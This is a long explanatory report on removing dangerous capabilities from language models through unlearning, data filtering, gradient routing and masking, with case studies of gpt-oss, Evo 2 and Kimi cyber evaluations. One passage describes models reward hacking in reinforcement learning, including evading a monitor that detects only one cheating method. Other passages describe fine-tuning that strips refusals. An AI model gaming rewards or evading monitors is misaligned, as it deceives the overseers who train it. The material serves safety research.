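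RMU did worse in later tests. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, found that retraining a small model on just 64 examples reversed most of RMU's effect. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used RMU to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning returned the model to its original level in 50 steps, while models that had never trained on the biology articles needed at least 325. Researchers still use RMU, but mostly as a baseline for comparison with other methods.

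### Telling hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

A model may score low after unlearning because the knowledge is gone, or because the knowledge is still in the weights but no longer affects the output. Asking the model more questions can't reliably show which is true.

A relearning test can show whether a model still has hidden knowledge after unlearning. The tester fine-tunes the treated model and a control model, which has the same design but never had the knowledge, on the same material with the same settings. If the treated model improves much faster, it must have kept some of the knowledge. If the two improve at the same rate, the treated model has, by this measure, no advantage over one that never learned the subject.

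Relearning experiments need a control model trained from scratch on filtered data. Any capable model will learn some virology from virology papers, so a rising score alone doesn't show that anything was hidden. Training the control is expensive, which is why the clearest relearning experiments use small models and toy subjects.

Lee and colleagues ran an especially clean experiment. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which is the best result any unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it far faster than the control learned it. The same happened with a model that had learned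 multiplication and division and was then trained to imitate one that knew only addition and subtraction.

Since the models' outputs matched, the difference had to be in the weights. This is strong evidence that training a model to behave as if it lacks some knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, and it applies to refusal training at least as much as to unlearning.

Relearning tests can still mislead. A weak attack makes any method look durable, so Lee and colleagues repeated theirs at several learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) and counted the most successful attempt. General damage is harder to deal with. A model that has become worse at everything may relearn slowly because it is a poor learner, which looks like thorough removal. A fair comparison needs a control model with about the same general ability.

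### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

The same experiment pointed to a remedy. Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the control's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. Copying outputs had left the knowledge in place in a network that already held it, but the new model started without that knowledge and did not pick it up from the control's outputs.

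Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their large models. The proposal is therefore to unlearn the unwanted knowledge first, using RMU or a similar method, and then distil the unlearned model into a fresh one. The unlearned model no longer shows that knowledge in its outputs, so the fresh model has little of it to learn.

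This worked with three unlearning methods. The distilled models always relearned the unwanted capability more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. But the result depends on how well the initial unlearning works. RMU did badly on arithmetic, leaving a model with 62 per cent accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8 per cent on the unwanted ones, and distilling that model gave a less durable result. Another method, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on the unwanted subject, left accuracies of 80 and 1.3 per cent respectively.

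Compared with filtering, the attraction is that hardly anyone has to label anything. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, and the distillation step used unlabelled text. The drawback is the cost of training a second model. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again from nothing. Their method, UNDO, sets the starting weights of the new model to

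(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

and then distils the unlearned model into this damaged copy until it has recovered. (This α has nothing to do with the one in RMU.) At α = 0, nothing changes. As α approaches 1, hardly anything of the old network survives. More damage meant slower relearning but a longer repair. At the strongest setting, the model was as durable as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80 per cent of the compute.

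That is a modest saving for a developer who would otherwise have filtered, but a developer who already planned to distil the model gets the protection by adding little more than the unlearning step.

The test closest to practice used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, and the WMDP questions for biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects under seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. It also lowered the MMLU score by almost 5 per cent, and other methods offered a similar balance of durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a full repair would keep the durability and restore the score. The cybersecurity result is still useful because the main filtering experiments didn't cover that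 subject.

### Gradient routing

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge throughout the network. Pruning methods try to find and remove the relevant parts after training, but the pruned models tend to relearn quickly. Cloud and colleagues proposed choosing where the knowledge will be stored before training.

At each training step, a procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient, which specifies how to change each parameter, in direction and strength, to reduce the model's error on the current text. Gradient routing multiplies parts of this gradient by numbers that depend on the text. Multiplying by 1 leaves an update unchanged, and multiplying by 0 blocks it. The developer can choose the multipliers so that documents about virology change only the parameters assigned to virology. After training, the developer deletes those parameters and briefly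 trains the remaining ones on harmless text to repair the damage from the deletion.

A developer can simply leave out the virology documents it recognises, but the ones nobody recognises would stay in the training data, which is the reason to want a more complicated method. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single slot in the activations of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the tokens most strongly tied to that slot included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

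Once the parameters assigned to a subject have become useful for it, they also reduce the model's error on unlabelled text about that subject, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn. This effect, called absorption, requires the assigned parameters to be active when the model reads the unlabelled text. A rival method that kept separate modules for the two kinds of text failed as soon as some labels were missing, because the ordinary module had to learn the unlabelled stories by itself.

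The main test used a 28-million-parameter model and simple children's stories, and any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland counted as unwanted. When some of the unwanted stories were unlabeled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of the unwanted stories. When every story was labeled correctly, filtering was the most durable method, and routing did no better than RMU after Cloud and colleagues corrected for its general damage. The argument for routing therefore depends on labels being imperfect, as any real developer's would be.

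They also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "influenza" and "genome". Deleting the assigned parameters damaged the whole model, and the loss rose slightly more on ordinary web text than on virology papers. After a short repair and retraining on two virology papers, which is a very weak attack, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value for virology but only 0.03 above it for web text. The gap was almost as large when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the effect wasn't limited to those words.

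### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It divides the parameters in every layer into a small "forget" group and a large "retain" group. In their main experiment, the forget group in each layer contained one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units that process each token.

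When a training text has a "dangerous" label, the model reads it using all its parameters, and the procedure computes the gradient as usual. It then sets the retain group's part to zero before updating anything. In its simplest form, with η as the learning rate, the update is

forget parameters ← forget parameters − η × their gradient

retain parameters ← retain parameters

For text confidently labelled harmless, the procedure does roughly the reverse by switching off the forget group while the model reads, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. The remaining text, which is most of the data, updates both groups as usual. At the end of training, the developer sets the forget parameters to zero.

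The earlier form of gradient routing blocked the gradient during the backward pass. This disturbed the updates of parameters it was not meant to affect, and still let some dangerous text change the ordinary parameters. Masking the updates after the gradients are computed avoids both problems, and the difference was large in practice. The earlier form finished training with about the same performance on Wikipedia text as a filtered model had a fifth of the way through.

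#### Mislabelled text

To measure the effect of labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. When a fifth were unlabelled, about 144 million tokens of Spanish went through normal training. The finished model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled material had leaked into the remaining parameters.

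Filtering offers no such protection, because the model learns fully from whatever gets past the filter. The leak also shrank steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, it would ease the worry that larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. But commercial models are far larger than 64 million parameters, and the trend may not hold at that size.

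Even here, masking weakened the model's English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, it removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter, but the model's English was only as good as that of a filtered model 80 per cent of the way through training.

#### Biology on Wikipedia

The larger experiment used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia with labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. One comparison model was trained without the biology articles (the weak filter), and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science (the strict filter).

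Shilov and colleagues converted each model's loss into the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine. The table gives this compute as a share of the full training run. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed in fine-tuning to catch up with the unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry, environment (%) | General knowledge (%) | Biology tokens to recover |
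|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 1 | 62 | 95 | 92 million |

Masking left the model with the least knowledge of biology and preserved much more of its knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. Presumably the model could still learn medicine from an article on malaria, while more of the article's biology went to the forget group.

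The compute penalty for masking is usually given as 5 per cent on general knowledge, relative to a model with no safeguard, though the paper also gives it as 6. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge, because the training time saved on biology went to other subjects. For a developer choosing between masking and a weak filter, the relevant comparison is therefore between 95 and 110 per cent of the unfiltered model's compute, a difference about three times the usual figure.

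Masking was no more durable than the strict filter. Its often-quoted sevenfold advantage is over RMU, which took only 13 million tokens of fine-tuning to undo. Shilov and colleagues then repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, so that their general ability matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, although it learned faster at the beginning. The researchers suspect that masking erased some of the biology only superficially.

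All of these results measure loss. The models were too small to answer WMDP questions sensibly, so nobody knows how the loss figures would translate into practical ability. Shilov and colleagues also expect masking, like filtering, to be vulnerable to documents supplied in the prompt. The method seems best understood as a form of filtering that uses more compute but gives some protection against missed documents.

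### Two models from one training run

Masking, unlike filtering, can produce both a full model and a reduced one from a single pretraining run. The model keeps everything it learned, including the dangerous material, until the developer deletes the forget parameters, so the developer can save a copy first. The developer could then publish the reduced model and reserve the full one for approved users, but would have two models to maintain.

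Someone who downloads the reduced model can't turn the missing parameters back on, because the file doesn't contain them. On its own servers, the developer could load those parameters for one customer and leave them out for another. Cloud and colleagues suggest that isolating a capability could also help with blocking. If one region of the network handles the dangerous subject, strong activity there could serve as an alarm.

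The full model has to be good at the dangerous subject, or approved users have no reason to want it. In the standard set-up, the Wikipedia model wasn't good at biology even before deletion. It predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the compute, probably because the biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 hidden units per layer.

Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the forget group to 256 units and let biology articles update some shared parameters as well. The full model's biology performance improved to that of an ordinary model trained with 70 per cent of the compute, and its general knowledge barely changed. But the reduced model's biology performance also rose, from 1 to 12 per cent on the same measure, whereas a weak filter would have left it at 5 per cent. Loosening the isolation therefore improved the full model but left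 more biology knowledge in the reduced one. Neither setting produced a pair of models that a developer would be likely to release.

Nobody has published a demonstration at the scale of the leading commercial models. The evidence that one pretraining run can produce both a full and a reduced model comes from a 254-million-parameter network with a simpler design than the mixture-of-experts networks that many large models use.

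Newer work has applied routing to larger models, but for a different purpose and at a later stage of training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in reinforcement learning by cheating on the task. They added two small sets of parameters to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When a monitoring program flagged an attempt as cheating, they updated only one of the two sets, which they deleted after training.

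The monitor could detect only one of three ways to cheat. When Ward and colleagues used it in the usual way, to subtract points for cheating, the model stopped using that trick and learned another, which it used in about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. The share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. A version of the method that learned from recorded examples also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters.

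This suggests that a developer could confine what a coding model learns from break-in exercises to a set of added parameters, then ship the public version without them. This would take much less compute than masking from the start of pretraining. But the model would keep whatever it learned about attacks in pretraining, because the method would isolate only what reinforcement learning adds. No one has reported trying it on hacking skills.

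### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The experiments so far used small models or stand-in subjects. In August 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, a large model that it was about to publish. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous an attacker could make the model after downloading it. They assumed the attacker had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

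They fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open Chinese models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The threshold of concern was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

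Further training removed the refusals almost completely, with little effect on general ability. The biology version then scored much higher on several tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored below it on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. On most of OpenAI's own tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

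The cybersecurity version hardly improved. It stayed below o3 on every test, and on simulated networks no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints. The model failed mostly because it mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. A model that is generally better at long tasks would avoid many of these failures without learning anything new about hacking, so this result is weak evidence about the stronger open models released since.

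OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that neither version had reached "High". The findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

This test measured how far an attacker could get, not whether the effect of OpenAI's data filter lasted. A relearning test would have needed a second gpt-oss trained without the filter. The closest comparison was with o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar general ability. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to about half their size for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini. The two models did about equally well in biology.

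This seems to be the negative result that O'Brien found hard to reconcile with his own, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A large model can learn most of a subject from the half of a dataset that remains after halving, whereas EleutherAI tried to remove every document on its chosen topics. OpenAI had also deleted documents with its CBRN filter. Wallace and colleagues didn't put those back during fine-tuning, and they say that doing so might have made the model more dangerous. An attacker with a good collection of virology papers could therefore do better than OpenAI's test suggests.

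### Genome models trained without viruses

Evo 2, the genome model trained without viruses that infect animals and plants, is a more direct test because its developers announced what they had left out and published the weights.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests on the 7-billion-parameter version, comparing the published model with copies fine-tuned on viral sequences. The tests measure how well each model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and the severity of the disease a virus causes. For the last two, the researchers also trained probes, which can find information in the model's activations that its outputs don't show.

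Fine-tuning the model on related viruses restored its ability to predict the sequences of a species that the researchers had held back, because the relatives were similar enough to that species. The researchers concluded that excluding the data had not made the model resistant to tampering. In EleutherAI's experiment, by contrast, filtering remained fairly effective after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

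The difference may come from the subject matter. Evolution reuses genetic material, so related viruses share much of their sequence, and a model trained on every other branch of life has already learned many of the general patterns. Fewer texts closely resemble a written laboratory method. The measurements also differ, and predicting the next letter of a genome falls far short of designing a working virus.

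Later work includes a study by Black and colleagues, mentioned in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), of whether data exclusion in open genome models survives adversarial fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* studies the same question in protein models. It compares each fine-tuned model with an unfiltered one of the same size, which shows how much of the lost ability has come back, as a before-and-after comparison cannot.

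Of the protein study's 1,461 sequences from viruses that infect humans, 926 come from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. A model that relearned only retroviruses would appear to have recovered most of what it had lost. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with retroviruses removed from both the fine-tuning data and the test.

Someone who wants to train a published genome model on the data its developers left out can find that data more easily than they could for a language model. Public databases already sort it by species, and the developers have announced which part they excluded.

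## Why a capability can survive the removal of its training data

The developers of Evo 2 could identify the sequences they wanted to leave out. Hacking material is harder to identify, because most of what an attacker does at a keyboard is ordinary programming. A model might become good at hacking after reading very little about attacks, so a developer could remove every document on the subject and still end up with a model that hacks well. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security material from the later training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in October 2026 it published figures that give a first idea of how much ability can remain.

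### Facts and skills

A fact here means information that a model can learn only from documents that state it, such as which receptor a virus uses to enter a cell. Scientists found this by experiment, and a model could not reliably infer it from a school textbook. Such facts appear in a limited number of documents. If a filter removes nearly all of those documents, the model won't learn the fact, which is roughly what happened in *Deep Ignorance*.

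A skill is the ability to do something in many situations, including new ones. To write an exploit, a person reads unfamiliar code, works out what the program does with its memory, guesses which input would break it, tries it, reads the error and tries again. A programmer does nearly the same when debugging. No single document contains this skill, and a model learns a little of it from each of millions of documents that never mention security.

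Real capabilities combine facts and skills. An exploit writer needs to know how an operating system protects its memory, and a virologist needs practical skill as well as facts. But multiple-choice tests such as WMDP mostly measure knowledge of facts, so filtering's good results on them are weak evidence that it removes skills.

A model can also make up for a missing fact more easily in some fields than in others. A model working on software can run its code, see within seconds whether it crashes, and try hundreds of ideas with little effort. An experiment on a virus takes days, and somebody has to carry it out by hand. This difference alone would make filtering less effective in cybersecurity than in biology.

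### The argument against narrow filtering

Narrow filtering removes only material that is directly about the dangerous activity and keeps general text on programming or biology. The argument that it fails for skills goes like this:

1. Most of the abilities that make up a dangerous skill also have harmless uses.
2. A developer who wants a competitive model will train it in those abilities anyway.
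3. A sufficiently capable model can combine them to do a dangerous task that it has never practised.
4. While it works, it can get whatever specialised facts it still lacks from the prompt, from a search tool or by experiment.
5. So narrow filtering leaves most of the skill in place, and a filter broad enough to remove the skill would also remove abilities that the developer wants to keep.

Most of the abilities that hacking requires are clearly harmless, and AI developers want their models to have them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, turned partial access to a system into a complete attack. The model adapted published exploit techniques, built its own tools, worked out why an attempt had failed and checked each stage before going on. Only the exploit techniques are specific to hacking, and any employer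 would want a programmer who could do the rest.

It is much less certain that a model can combine these abilities for a task it has never practised. Many excellent programmers have never written an exploit and would need a lot of practice before they could. The filtering experiments could not settle this because their models were too small to do such work even when trained on all the data. It also becomes more plausible that a model can combine abilities this way as models improve, so a filter that works on one generation may fail on the next.

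Some evidence supports the claim about missing facts. EleutherAI's filtered models could use a dangerous abstract when someone put it in the prompt, and an agent (a model that runs programs and searches by itself) can fetch such documents without a person choosing them. However, a model that has never seen a technique may not know what to search for.

Even if every premise is true, a developer can't work out from the argument how much of a skill narrow filtering would leave. It might be 95 per cent or 60 per cent. Finding out requires training the same model with and without the material and comparing the two.

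### How well Kimi K3 could hack

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their joint tests of the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for each stage of an exploit, from causing a crash to taking full control. K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model at such tasks, scored 24 per cent. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American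 models. K3 made partial progress on many flaws but never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to make the target run any instructions the attacker chooses. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also ran K3 on a cyber range, a simulated company network with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. They estimate that the full path would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole path in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

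UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, but they cast some doubt on the argument against narrow filtering. K3 was a strong general model and good at programming, yet it could not complete a single exploit on ExploitBench, so general ability was evidently not enough by itself.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about attacks, so a training set of Fable's answers would contain a lot of programming and very little hacking. If this is right, K3 was an accidental trial of narrow filtering, and the filtering worked fairly well. But the explanation depends on the accusation being true, and K3's weakness could have other causes. Irregular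 found K3 strong on short, self-contained security tasks, including some that involved browser exploitation, so K3 may have lacked the ability to finish long tasks more than it lacked knowledge of attacks.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Three months later, on 23 October, Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with far more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The company put the model online immediately and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

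As this training went on, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this understates how deliberate the training was, since somebody had chosen to include the security exercises.

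For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It did not repeat K3's original pretraining, so the model retained whatever it had learned about attacks then.

The company then measured the effect on its own exploit test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It passes if it achieves arbitrary code execution in any of three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

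| Model | Solved (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5 | 9.5 |

With the security material included, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. Removing that material reduced the gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the released model still improved by 47.7 points.

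By the same figures, the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. An attacker who needs one working exploit and can choose among many flaws will hardly notice. But if each attempt is independent, an attacker whose plan needs four exploits to work in a row would succeed 67 per cent of the time with the unreduced model and 43 per cent with the released one.

Percentage points can also understate an effect near the top of a scale, where there is little room to improve. CAISI avoids this by comparing odds. On Moonshot's test, the odds of success were about 1 to 2 for K3, 9.5 to 1 for the unreduced K3.1 Pro and 4.3 to 1 for the released version. On a log-odds scale, the removal withheld a little over a quarter of the gain from K3 to the unreduced K3.1 Pro.

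None of these fractions is precise. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. If the test is that small, removing the data lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be luck, though the rise from 7 to 17 could not.

### Why so much of the ability remained

The simplest explanation is that practice at general coding also made the model better at writing exploits. Independent results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), fit this explanation. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks, rose from 13 to 67 per cent. The score on a security test called CyberGym-E2E-AA rose from 58 to 95, and the firm's overall cyber index from 41 to 64. Scores that depend more on knowledge and scientific reasoning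 barely moved. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, went from 47 to 52 per cent, and a physics test from 23 to 25.

So K3.1 Pro mainly became better at finishing long tasks, and its hacking improved along with everything else. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had produced similar evidence a year earlier, when the model failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly and gave up too early. If K3 mainly lacked persistence and debugging skill, ordinary software exercises would teach both, and removing the security exercises would make little difference.

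But K3 may also have drawn on its pretraining data, which probably included a great deal of web text about software flaws. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make better use of knowledge it already has. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times weaker when it began 40 per cent of the way through training, and Moonshot began filtering only after pretraining was over. Its result is therefore evidence about late filtering, and a model pretrained without any text about exploits might have scored well below 81 per cent.

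A third possibility is that the filter missed security knowledge scattered through bug reports, patches and code comments. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information on the training data, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the removal was.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A better filter would help if much of the material got through, and an earlier one would help if the knowledge came from pretraining. If the ability came from general coding practice, neither would help much, and the only way to make the model worse at hacking would be to make it worse at programming. To separate these causes, a developer would have to pretrain a model without security text and then give it the same later training. That experiment would be very expensive at K3's size, but running it on a smaller coding model might still be informative.

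### Moonshot's release principle

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. Moonshot believes K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

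Moonshot argues that open access also benefits defenders. An organisation with the weights can inspect its own software, including old systems that hardly anyone reviews, without sending the code to another company. Moonshot also argues that such capabilities should spread gradually. It may have had a legal motive for restraint as well, because a week before the launch China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict tools that find software flaws.

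Moonshot deserves credit for stating a principle and publishing a with-and-without comparison, which few developers have done. But the principle is weak because it sets no upper limit. As closed models improve, it allows open models to become more dangerous too, provided they are released a little later. It also compares models' abilities but ignores how people can access them. The closed models ahead of K3.1 Pro are available to the public only with safeguards that their developers control, whereas anyone can run K3.1 Pro without safeguards. An open release can therefore enable an anonymous attacker to do more, even if the model doesn't advance the frontier.

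A better defence of the release is that it added little to what attackers could already download, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released version on the same test. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's model. If the test has 21 tasks, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from one task ahead of DeepSeek's model to one task behind it.

### The December test of K3.1 Pro

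On 8 December 2026 AISI published its own results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares Kimi with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the one used for K3. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test conditions. Both models had the same standard set of hacking tools, no internet connection and up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 and ran Kimi as Moonshot offers it to customers.

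| Range | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Attacker starts inside; antivirus on every machine, signed network traffic | Finished 3 of 10; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Attacker starts outside without a password; patched machines, one vulnerable website | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
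| Zero Energy | No planted way in, and none known after a security review | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, 3 successes against 2 is no evidence that Kimi is better, and AISI does not treat it as such. The average steps give a firmer basis for calling the models comparable. A successful Kimi run cost about $42. The result is also limited because nobody was defending these networks and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, so K3.1 Pro was well short of the December frontier.

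Kimi refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not need to jailbreak or modify it. This is not very surprising, because removing training data does not teach a model to refuse.

This test can't show that Moonshot's removal failed, because AISI ran only the released version. The unreduced version might also have finished Doing Life three times out of ten, or it might have finished seven times. The results for K3 can't serve as the comparison, because K3 attacked a different and less well-defended network with half the token budget. K3.1 Pro is clearly the stronger attacker, but most of its extra training had nothing to do with security, and these results don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the removal.

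The ranges also measure a different ability from Moonshot's test. Moonshot tested whether the model could write new exploits against real software, and AISI did not test exploit development. A model can get through much of a badly configured network with known techniques, stolen passwords and repeated attempts. The removal may have weakened one of these abilities and left the other almost unchanged.

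A proper comparison would run both versions of K3.1 Pro on the same ranges, with the same budget and far more than ten attempts. Distinguishing a 40 per cent success rate from a 30 per cent one takes about 350 attempts with each version. Moonshot trained the unreduced version for its own comparison, so it could let an outside institute run the test without publishing anything dangerous.

The December test measures how much ability remains after the removal, which for most purposes matters more than how much was removed. The owner of a small company network cares how well a freely available model can break in, and much less about whether it would have been even better without the removal.

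### The time gap between open and closed models

AISI tracks how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It put the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes the basis for the July estimate. On 70 narrow security tests, the open model GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The gap was somewhat wider on the longer cyber ranges. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz separately guessed that K3's gap in general ability was at least four months and probably six.

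K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed in November. AISI concludes that the lag between closed and open models has stayed roughly the same, while the capabilities that reach open models after that lag have become more advanced. Closed models made some of their largest jumps in hacking in the spring of 2026, and open models are now making those jumps after the usual delay. Mowshowitz makes a related point about K3, which is that the gap is fewer months than it used to be but more happens in each month.

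A developer of open models can use the gap to judge how useful a removal is. K3.1 Pro came 14 weeks after K3. If the exploit score had risen evenly over that time, the 9.5 points Moonshot withheld would equal a little over two weeks of progress, or about four weeks on the odds scale. Progress is never that even, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that an attacker who finds K3.1 Pro slightly too weak would not have to wait long for a better model, and could try DeepSeek's in the meantime. A removal of this size causes a useful delay only if the other leading open developers do the same.

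If a closed developer removed a hacking ability completely from its public model, attackers could still get a similar ability from an open model some months later. The removal would then protect less, while legitimate users would still lack the ability. Defenders can use those months to find and patch the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit, and AISI values the delay mainly for this advance notice. It expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

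The gap between open and closed models also depends on whether open developers choose to remove dangerous capabilities. If removal worked well and all of them did it, open models would fall further behind in hacking than in programming. There is no sign of this so far in K3.1 Pro, which trailed Mythos 5 by about as much as earlier open models trailed their closed counterparts.

### Narrow and broad filtering in biology

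Biology should be a better subject for filtering, because more of the danger lies in facts, but Anthropic decided against relying on it. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained why in a 2026 post on X. He granted that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if a model doesn't know the dangerous material. But when Anthropic removed only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons, the effect on the model's abilities in those fields was fairly small.

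Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the model much less useful to scientists. He also expected the problem to get worse as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering out data that teaches models to do such research, but did not find the results reassuring enough. The company preferred classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them. Wei thought filtering could still make sense in fields with little legitimate use.

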